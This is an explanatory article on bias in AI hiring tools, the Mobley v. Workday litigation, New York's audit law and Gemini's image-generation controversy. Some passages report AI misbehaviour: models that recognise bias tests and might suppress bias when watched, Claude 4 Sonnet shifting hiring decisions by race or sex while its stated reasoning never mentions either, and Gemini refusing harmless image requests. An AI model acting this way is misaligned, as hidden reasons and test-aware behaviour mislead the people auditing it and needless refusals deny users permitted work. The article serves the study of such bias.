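In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models from eight developers. They took about 6,000 real American adverts for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applications for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Only the name differed, with one distinctively White and the other distinctively Black. They gave each model one application at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

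The oldest model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023. It gave both applications the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It approved only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in approval rates is therefore

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer don't affect the difference in approval rates. If both got a yes in A pairs, the approval rate is (A + 953)/24,024 for White names and (A + 443)/24,024 for Black names, and A cancels when we subtract. Only the 1,396 split pairs help to rule out chance, and about 698 would have favored each group if names made no difference. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired data, takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts one, squares the result and divides by the total number of split pairs. This gives about 186, and chance alone would produce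 a value above 10.8 only once in a thousand tries.

None of the thirteen newer models clearly favoured White names. Gao and colleagues repeated the test for sex on all but one of the models, using 48,048 pairs. In the table, gaps are in percentage points, and "none clear" means chance could explain the difference.

| Model | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Race gap favours | Sex gap favours |
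|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | None clear | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | None clear | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | Black, 0.37 | None clear |
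| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | None clear | Women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | Black, 0.40 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | None clear | None clear |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the sex gap for Gemma are no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many models. The other gaps remain significant.

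Gao and colleagues suggest that early models copied the prejudice in their training text, that developers' later training in good behaviour pushed them past neutral, and that some have since moved back. OpenAI's three commercial models fit this account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, does not, and the evidence about early models comes from a single 2023 model. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older systems, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, and found that, overall, they were already more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé.

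GPT-oss-120b had no clear race gap, yet its answer changed in 12% of pairs when only the name changed. Some of these splits may be ordinary variation between runs. But an applicant who loses an interview because of a name is not helped if someone in another group gains one for the same reason, and an employer who compared only group averages would not notice either case.

### The comparison with human recruiters

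Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points with a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters, which they take from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* by Kline, Rose and Walters. For that study, published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies, and the main gap they reported was 2.1 points. Compared with that 2.1-point figure, the model's gap is about the same as human recruiters' rather than larger.

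The same gap in percentage points can be a larger or smaller relative difference, depending on the overall rate. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants, so the 2.1-point gap meant they contacted White-named applicants about 9% more often than Black-named ones. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91%, so its equal gap meant it approved White-named applicants only about 2% more often. The model's disparity is the larger one when rejections are compared instead. It rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often than White-named ones, whereas Black-named applicants were about 3% more likely to hear nothing from employers.

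Human bias also varied between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the most biased fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women had equal chances on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An applicant who applies to a biased employer may therefore do better at the next one. If many employers used the same model with similar prompts, however, even a small bias would affect the applicant at each of them.

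### An audit that found no bias

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with 40,726 requests, mostly about job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. In each of these fields, they presented 12 profiles under 40 names each. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four profiles. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them but penalized some when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to know whether this also happened elsewhere.

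None of the study's 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after a correction for multiple comparisons. The comparisons were between Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and White ones, and between women and men, across three fields and three formats. The correction was needed because about two of 36 comparisons would look significant by chance under the usual standard, even if the models had no bias. In hiring, the approval rate was 0.2 points lower for Black names than for White ones, with a plausible range from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

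A result like this can mean that there is no bias or that the test is not sensitive enough to detect it. To find out which, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis found them. It recovered 96% of the largest disparity and 76% of one half that size, but could not distinguish two smaller ones, a fifth and a tenth of the largest, from zero. The audit would therefore have caught a large bias in those rankings but might have missed a small one.

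Vohra and Ravikiran then collected more hiring rankings, which let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place in a list of four. That is smaller than the largest penalty in the charitable-aid study. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage. In hiring, the models also rated Black-named applicants 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale. This difference was not statistically significant after the correction, but it appeared in four of the five models.

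Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues gave it 48,048 applications and found that it favoured Black names by about one point. Vohra and Ravikiran asked it for 480 yes-or-no hiring decisions on 12 profiles. A name can change a decision only when the applicant is borderline, and few of the 12 profiles may have been borderline. The two audits therefore contradict each other less than their headline findings suggest.

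### List order and tests the models recognize

The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from the order in which candidates were listed. Candidates at the top of a list of four gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the margin of error is too wide to be sure that order mattered more than race or sex.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) likewise found no overall effect of names in four other models. It also found a strong effect of order, but the advantage went to whoever came last. Given a stronger and a weaker résumé, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer can shuffle the list so that order favors no group, but luck still decides some cases. Running each comparison in several orders would reduce the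 effect of luck but cost more.

Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether models recognize a bias test. In the most obvious version, they asked models to rank four copies of one profile under names from four racial groups. The models declared a tie every time. When the researchers later showed them the request and asked what it was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

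The models also tied every set in which the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and a tie is the right answer for identical applicants, so the ties don't show that the models were suppressing a bias. A test this obvious can't distinguish an unbiased model from one that suppresses its bias when tested.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised sets, which mixed strong and weak profiles and gave each racial group every level of quality equally often. The models' responses to these sets mentioned a bias test unprompted only 2% of the time. When a multiple-choice question offered that explanation, the models selected it for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of control sets that contained no comparison between groups. The question seems to have prompted the answer, much as sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to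 want, can distort political tests. When the models were shown one application at a time, their responses never mentioned a bias test unprompted, which makes the one-at-a-time method of Gao and colleagues less open to this objection.

The audit nearly led to a false accusation of bias. Under one rewording of the instructions, Black-named applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White-named ones, but the schedule had accidentally given the Black-named applicants weaker profiles. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared scores on the same profiles, the rewording changed the gap between the groups by only 0.01 points.

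### Why the audits disagree

Whether a model appears to favour women or men can depend on the question as well as the model. GPT-4o-mini favoured women for phone interviews in the audit by Gao and colleagues. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model what salary each applicant should expect, and its estimates were $899 higher on average for the male version of a résumé. They tested five models on 2,484 résumés, each in versions for two sexes and six ethnic groups, and had every model act both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. All ten combinations of model and role gave men higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. Gerszberg and colleagues found both patterns in one set of tests, with women more likely to be hired but most models suggesting lower pay for them. Across all industries combined, the pay gap was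 under three cents on the dollar.

Audits also signal identity in different ways. The applications Keita and colleagues used had names, titles, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. They varied the descriptions separately on 300 of the résumés. The masculine descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role they tested, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Some of the descriptions, such as "business leader", could reasonably affect pay, so not all of the gap is a response to the applicant's sex.

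*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared cues to users' race in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. On average, responses to Black and White users differed little or not at all when the cue was a name, but often differed when the user wrote in African American English or stated their race. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the gap depended on the cue. The study did not test hiring decisions, but its results are a reason not to treat an audit based on names as evidence of how a model would treat an applicant whose cover letter is in dialect.

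The realism of the prompt may matter most. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with the short prompts of earlier studies and told the models not to discriminate. Racial gaps in interview rates were small. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, differences in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates and women.

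The phrases about diversity in Meta's description might have explained the result, but gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted them. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who checked it would have found nothing suspicious. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts with no employer in them, so we can't infer from their result how the newer models would behave in a test like this one.

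The wording of the job advert can also shift scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate how well a job suited a candidate whose sex or race the prompt stated explicitly. Women's average score fell from 7.53 out of 10 for adverts that stressed cooperation to 6.72 for adverts seeking competitive, decisive people. Men's fell less, from 7.11 to 6.85. The penalty for women is mainly relative to the cooperative adverts, where they scored higher than men. With the competitive adverts, they scored 0.13 points lower than men.

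The figures for race need similar care.

| Advert | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcomes underrepresented groups | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| Stresses cultural fit and polish | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that language about cultural fit penalizes minority candidates, because Black candidates' scores fell by 2.20 points and White candidates' by 1.00. But White candidates had the lowest average score under both the cultural-fit adverts and the welcoming ones. They call White candidates' low score under the welcoming adverts "prosocial overcorrection". A model may also have followed the literal wording of those adverts, which invited underrepresented candidates to apply.

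### Removing names, adding instructions and editing the model

Deleting the name is the simplest remedy. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, which five models scored from 1 to 10. With names visible, women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. Telling the models to ignore name and sex reduced the gap to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance. Removing the names eliminated almost all of the gap.

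That success was close to guaranteed, because the male and female versions were identical without names. Real résumés contain other clues. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Deleting names can also interfere with the screening itself. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests when a privacy filter replaced names with a placeholder.

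Instructions are easy to add to a prompt, but they don't reliably reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks tried four, ranging from a reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and these kept gaps small only in the simple prompts. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither a statement about diversity nor a request for reasons consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons mainly reduced hiring overall, making the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

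Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's internal representation of race and sex. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran short artificial scenarios about Black and White people through the model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, roughly a line with one group toward each end. They did the same for men and women. Whenever the model then read a real résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint of each line:

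v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction (scaled to length one), v·u is the position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, the midpoint is 2. Résumés at 2.6 and 1.2 both move to 2, while the rest of each activation stays the same. The model can still read the name, but it is much less able to use the race or sex that the name suggests.

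In realistic prompts, the edit brought every gap below 2.5 points and most below 1. It also worked in the college test, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. An employer needs access to the model's internals to make the edit. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give that access to customers of their commercial models, so those companies would have to make the edit themselves. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only for Black and White candidates and for men and women, so its effect on bias by age or disability is unknown.

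### Whether a tilt toward disadvantaged groups is discrimination

Gao and colleagues argue that a screener that favours either side fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. American law strongly supports them. The Civil Rights Act forbids employment discrimination by race or sex, and its wording does not limit this to minorities or women. Kline and colleagues note that an employer whose decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race engages in disparate treatment, whatever the motive. A White applicant who loses an interview to an otherwise identical Black applicant has the same complaint as a Black applicant in the reverse case.

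A defender of the tilt can answer that a model is only one stage of hiring, and that people at a later stage may favor White applicants. Suppose recruiters contact 25% of the White applicants and 23% of the Black applicants who reach them, close to the rates Kline and colleagues found. If a model passes on 50% of White applicants, it would have to pass on 54% of Black applicants to give both groups the same 12.5% chance of being contacted. A model could offset human bias this way, but nobody has set its tilt to the right size. Most of the tilts Gao and colleagues measured are much smaller, and the largest ones in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts are far larger.

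The models' favouritism also isn't targeted where it would do the most good. A model that favours Black applicants equally everywhere would do too little at the most biased companies and too much at fair ones. The American recruiters showed no average gap between male and female applicants for a model to offset. The case for favouring women is stronger in Japan, where they hold only about 11% of management posts, but Hoffstedde and colleagues found that the models also favoured women for nursing and secretarial jobs, most strongly for secretarial ones.

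A deeper argument for favouring disadvantaged applicants is that, when two people have identical résumés, the one who had to overcome discrimination to earn the same degree and jobs may be more able. That could justify a policy that an employer adopts openly and defends in court. But it is a much weaker justification for a preference that nobody chose, that appears or disappears depending on the text of a careers page, and that is missing from the model's stated reasons.

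Removing the model's bias would not make hiring neutral either, because the recruiters would still be biased. In the example above, if the model forwarded 50% of applicants from each group, White applicants would have a 12.5% chance of hearing from the employer and Black applicants would have an 11.5% chance.

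## The lawsuit over Workday's applicant screening

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. He had only his own rejections to go on, whereas researchers who audited language models could send each model thousands of applications and count the answers. His case has become a leading American test of whether applicants can hold a software vendor responsible for biased hiring. Nearly four years after he sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools are biased.

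### What Mobley alleges and what the tools do

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The federal district court for Northern California summarized his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's platform, and was rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

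He claims that Workday's tools learned from biased data and screen out applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. His résumé didn't state his race or age, but it listed a historically Black college and a graduation year of 1995. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on them.

Mobley's complaint cites an experimental Amazon tool that rated applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon made the tool ignore that word but could not be sure it wouldn't find other proxies for sex, and the company abandoned the project. Amazon's engineers could find the fault because they had access to the tool and its data,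 but Mobley does not have that access to Workday's software.

The dispute concerns three Workday features, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes from Workday's court filings. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job's requirements, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It denies liability and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

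That description is hard to reconcile with Workday's own website, which Mobley says advertised faster hiring by "automatically dispositioning" candidates or moving them forward. But a rejection in the middle of the night proves only that the process was automated. An employer's own simple rule, such as rejecting anyone who lacks a required licence, would produce the same email.

### Whether an applicant can sue the vendor

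The federal laws Mobley relies on apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) explains that she found his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that he had not made clear whose use of the tools he was challenging. After he added detail, she let much of the case go ahead in July 2024.

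Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. If employers let Workday's tools reject applicants, they have handed over part of their hiring, and she saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent if an employer used its software to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. She also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they could not be guilty of intentional discrimination, and nobody would be liable unless applicants could sue the vendor.

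She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. She let his disparate impact claims proceed because they do not require proof of intent.

At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Workday can still try to show that its customers make the decisions. The vendor's liability also does not excuse the employer. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

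### Conditional certification

On 16 May 2025, Lin conditionally certified a nationwide collective of applicants aged 40 and over. Workday objected that employers used its tools differently and that the group could include millions of people. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) quotes her reply that the members were "alike in the central way that matters", because Workday's system had allegedly scored or ranked all of them. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Clearinghouse) records that in July 2025 she extended the collective to people screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. More than 15,000 people have joined.

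The ruling conditionally certified a collective action, but several websites have called it a class action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) makes this mistake in its headline, although the article correctly says that Mobley met a "low bar" for a collective action. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* also says that a judge approved a class action. People belong to a collective only if they choose to join, whereas a class action for damages normally covers everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. A judge also needs much stronger evidence to certify a class. Conditional certification mainly allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants. Lin did not find that the tools were biased, and she can dissolve the collective after seeing the evidence.

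Workday asked her to do that on 10 November 2026, arguing that no evidence shows its AI scored the people who joined the collective. The same day, it opposed the plaintiffs' request to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Mills reports that the hearing on the collective is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the collective's members would have to sue individually, which few rejected applicants could afford.

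Workday's argument is reasonable. If a hospital and a bank configure the tools differently, a 55-year-old rejected by one may have little in common with a 55-year-old rejected by the other. The plaintiffs need to show that some shared component of the software disadvantages older people whatever the settings.

### The rulings on age, California law and disability

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing considers the argument weak, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted it. If the appeals court for California did the same, the collective's claim would fail even if the tools were biased. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused in the summer to let Workday appeal this point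 before the case ends.

In June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for plaintiffs who live and applied for jobs elsewhere. HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to the state because Workday has its headquarters in California and designed and maintains its tools there.

Lin also let a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer claim disability discrimination. In March she had dismissed that claim because nothing in the complaint suggested the software could detect either condition. The plaintiffs then alleged that it could infer illness from proxies such as gaps in employment and medical leave. As Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains, Workday argued only that the plaintiffs had no permission to add this theory, so Lin did not decide whether it was plausible. She dismissed a new claim about Asian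 American applicants because the plaintiffs lacked permission to add it. The claim about Black applicants continues.

### What each side has to prove

The plaintiffs must prove a disparity and trace it to a specific practice. In claims about race or sex, the defendant must then prove business necessity. If it does, the plaintiffs must identify a less discriminatory alternative.

The 15,000 people in the collective are relying on the weaker form of disparate impact claim, because employers can defend against age claims more easily. The Supreme Court has held that an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, not that it chose the least discriminatory method. A tool that rewarded recent experience with a particular program might pass this test even if another tool would exclude fewer older people.

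The plaintiffs first have to show the disparity, which requires counts of how many older and younger applicants each tool scored and how many in each group advanced. Mobley's rejections don't provide those counts. Lin found them enough to make his claim plausible, comparing them to more than 100 qualified applicants like him all failing at one employer. But Mobley's rejections shared an applicant as well as a vendor, so a weakness in his résumé might explain many of them.

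Chance could also explain some records like Mobley's. Suppose that 2% of applications for such jobs lead to an interview. Of 10,000 people who each applied for 100 jobs, about 1,300 would get no interviews by chance alone. If the rate were 5%, only about 60 would. Without knowing the rate for similar applicants, nobody can tell how unusual his experience was.

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the information they asked for. They wanted to know the group membership of people in the data used to check the models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). In May 2026, the court ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because its contracts say the customers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*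 that some companies the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday instead.

The court ordered Workday to hand over federal filings about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same screening tools in its own hiring. One of these filings, the annual EEO-1 report, counts employees by race, sex and type of job. It doesn't record their ages or count the applicants Workday turned down.

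A correspondence audit would not isolate the software's effect either. Researchers could send fictitious applications to Workday's customers, but they would see only each employer's reply, which reflects the software's score, the employer's own rules and the recruiter's judgment together.

### Privilege and the incentive to test

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the test data, code and results. Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, explains that Workday succeeded because its lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose of the testing was to obtain legal advice, and the company had not given the results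 to a regulator.

A company that tests its software without privilege takes a legal risk that it would avoid by not testing. If it finds a disparity, it has produced the evidence that plaintiffs find hardest to get, along with proof that it knew about the disparity. Bussing acknowledges that employers who look for problems may find them, but still advises them to monitor their hiring and to involve a lawyer who can protect the information.

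The argument for privilege is that companies will test and fix more if the results can't be used against them. That argument depends on the results reaching people who can change the software. Workday limited access to those who needed the tests for legal advice, which protected the company in court but may have made the tests less useful to its engineers. Applicants and employers have to take the company's word for what it found.

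Workday's silence about the results doesn't imply that they were bad, because relying on favourable results might force it to disclose the data behind them. It kept its privilege partly because it had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep privileged tests separate from those they run for regulators. A company that followed this advice could know of a disparity that its official audit didn't cover.

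### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary comparing selection rates or scores by race and sex, and tell candidates that they use the tool. Mills puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must meet, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

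In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that definition, and outsiders usually can't tell whether an employer uses such a tool.

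A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller offers better evidence of noncompliance. The city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

Employers have the same reason to avoid publishing audits as Workday has to keep its tests privileged, since a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it runs little risk if the city rarely checks. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results. Even full compliance would do little to help the older applicants suing Workday, because the law doesn't require auditors to compare candidates by age.

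## Google's image generator and the accusation of overcorrection

Auditors can check hiring software for bias by counting who advances. Accusations against image generators, which turn written prompts into pictures, instead concern how they portray people. Google tried to keep its generator from repeating stereotypes. In February 2024, critics accused the company of overcorrecting after its chatbot Gemini depicted German soldiers of the Nazi era as people of colour.

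### The stereotypes Google was trying to avoid

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion, a free generator, learned from more than five billion, gathered from the internet with little human selection. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) examined 300 images that Stable Diffusion produced for each of 14 jobs and three categories related to crime. About 3% of the pictures of judges showed women, although 34% of American judges were women. People with darker skin appeared in 70% of the pictures of fast-food workers, although 70% of those workers in the United States were White. Most of the pictures of dishwashers and social workers showed darker-skinned women.

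The comparison for fast-food workers is rougher than the one for judges because skin tone is not the same as race. The generator also did not exaggerate everything. More than 80% of the CEOs and lawyers it depicted had lighter skin, and more than 80% of American CEOs and lawyers are White.

Later versions of Stable Diffusion still draw too many men. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs. On average, women make up about half of American workers in those jobs, but only 24% of the pictures showed women. Even for the ten jobs historically associated with women, 58% of the pictures showed men. The overall share of men was 77% in the two oldest versions, 81% in the third and 70% in the newest. But the newest version drew 98% of pilots as men, a higher share than the earlier versions did.

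A small change in wording can reverse a stereotype. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) found that when Stable Diffusion was asked for "a person cleaning", every face had stereotypically feminine features. In Gupta and Brown's tests, 80% to 92% of the pictures of a "cleaner" showed men.

### What Gemini drew in February 2024

Google's Gemini began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, a user asked for a German soldier in 1943 and Gemini refused. The user tried again with the misspelling "Solidier" and received several people of colour in German uniforms, according to a New York Times article republished by the Bangkok Post. For The Verge's *Google apologizes for "missing the mark" after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024), a reporter asked for a US senator from the 1800s and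 got what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922.

Users also found that Gemini would generate images of Chinese or Black couples but not white ones. Those who asked for a white couple got a message that Gemini was avoiding "harmful stereotypes and biases". These comparisons amounted to a small correspondence audit, though the users' screenshots can't show how common the refusals were.

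Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke" (Morris, 2024). A 2025 executive order cited the episode. Right-wing commentators did the most to spread the story, but some critics supported Google's aim. The person who posted the images of soldiers, for example, wrote that portraying diversity was good in certain cases. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

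Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day, Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. According to the post, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had not accounted for requests where showing a range would be wrong. Gemini had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests.

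The first failure explains the results for soldiers and senators, and the second explains those for couples. A user who asks for a white couple has already specified race, so a rule for filling in missing details does not apply. Google could have fixed either failure without fixing the other.

### How a hidden instruction changes the picture

In many image generators, a language model expands the user's short prompt into a detailed description, and a second model draws an image from it. Developers can have the language model add details the user left out, including race and sex. This costs much less than collecting new pictures and retraining the generator.

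Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that Gemini rewrote requests and passed them to an image generator called Imagen 2. The article says there was probably an instruction to add diversity, but Google has not confirmed this. OpenAI has been more open about its methods. In 2022 it announced a technique for prompts that name no race or gender, such as "firefighter", and a spokesperson told New Scientist that the technique involved modifying prompts. In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was used.

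For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions to vague prompts because the people in early users' pictures were mostly white, young and female (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) reports that ChatGPT rewrote "a group of rich people" as "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" but added no mention of diversity to "rich people". Twenty requests for "a successful person" all produced someone who appeared to be a young white man. The added wording seemed to depend on the phrase "a group of", which has little to do with whether a picture needs variety.

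Suppose the hidden instruction is "if the user names no race, choose one at random". "A doctor" might become "a South Asian doctor", which is unobjectionable. "A 1943 German soldier" might become "a South Asian soldier in the German army, 1943", and the generator would draw that. Both stages would have worked as designed, but the instruction would be at fault because it checks whether the user named a race and ignores the date and country, which largely determine the soldier's race. The user sees only the picture and can't tell what was added to the prompt.

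OpenAI warned in October 2023, four months before Gemini's failure, that rewriting prompts "may alter the meaning of the prompt". Its early attempts sometimes added people to scenes that had none. OpenAI also tried having a second language model revise the rewritten prompt, which raised the score for following the company's guidelines from 64 to between 75 and 77. It launched DALL·E 3 without this step, citing speed, performance and user experience.

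### Three standards for a picture of a person

People who argue about these pictures often apply different standards. Some think the pictures should match the real or historical distribution of people, others that they should show an equal mix of groups, and others that the generator should follow the user's wording. *Generating the Modal Worker*, a 2025 study of fictional people described by language models, makes a similar distinction between "reality" and "balanced" models of representation.

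| Standard | "A doctor" | "A 1943 German soldier" |
|---|---|---|
| Match the distribution | About four women in ten pictures, by US figures | Almost always a white man |
| Equal mix | Five women in ten, and as many people from each ethnic group | Mostly people who would not have been in that army |
| Follow the wording | Any doctor at all | A soldier who fits the date and country |

An equal mix is defensible for the doctor because the picture shows nobody in particular, so no fact about the world makes a woman the wrong answer. The soldier is also invented, but the prompt refers to a real army, and a picture can misrepresent who served in it. It can also hide past injustice, as Gemini's pictures of senators did by showing women of colour in a chamber that excluded them.

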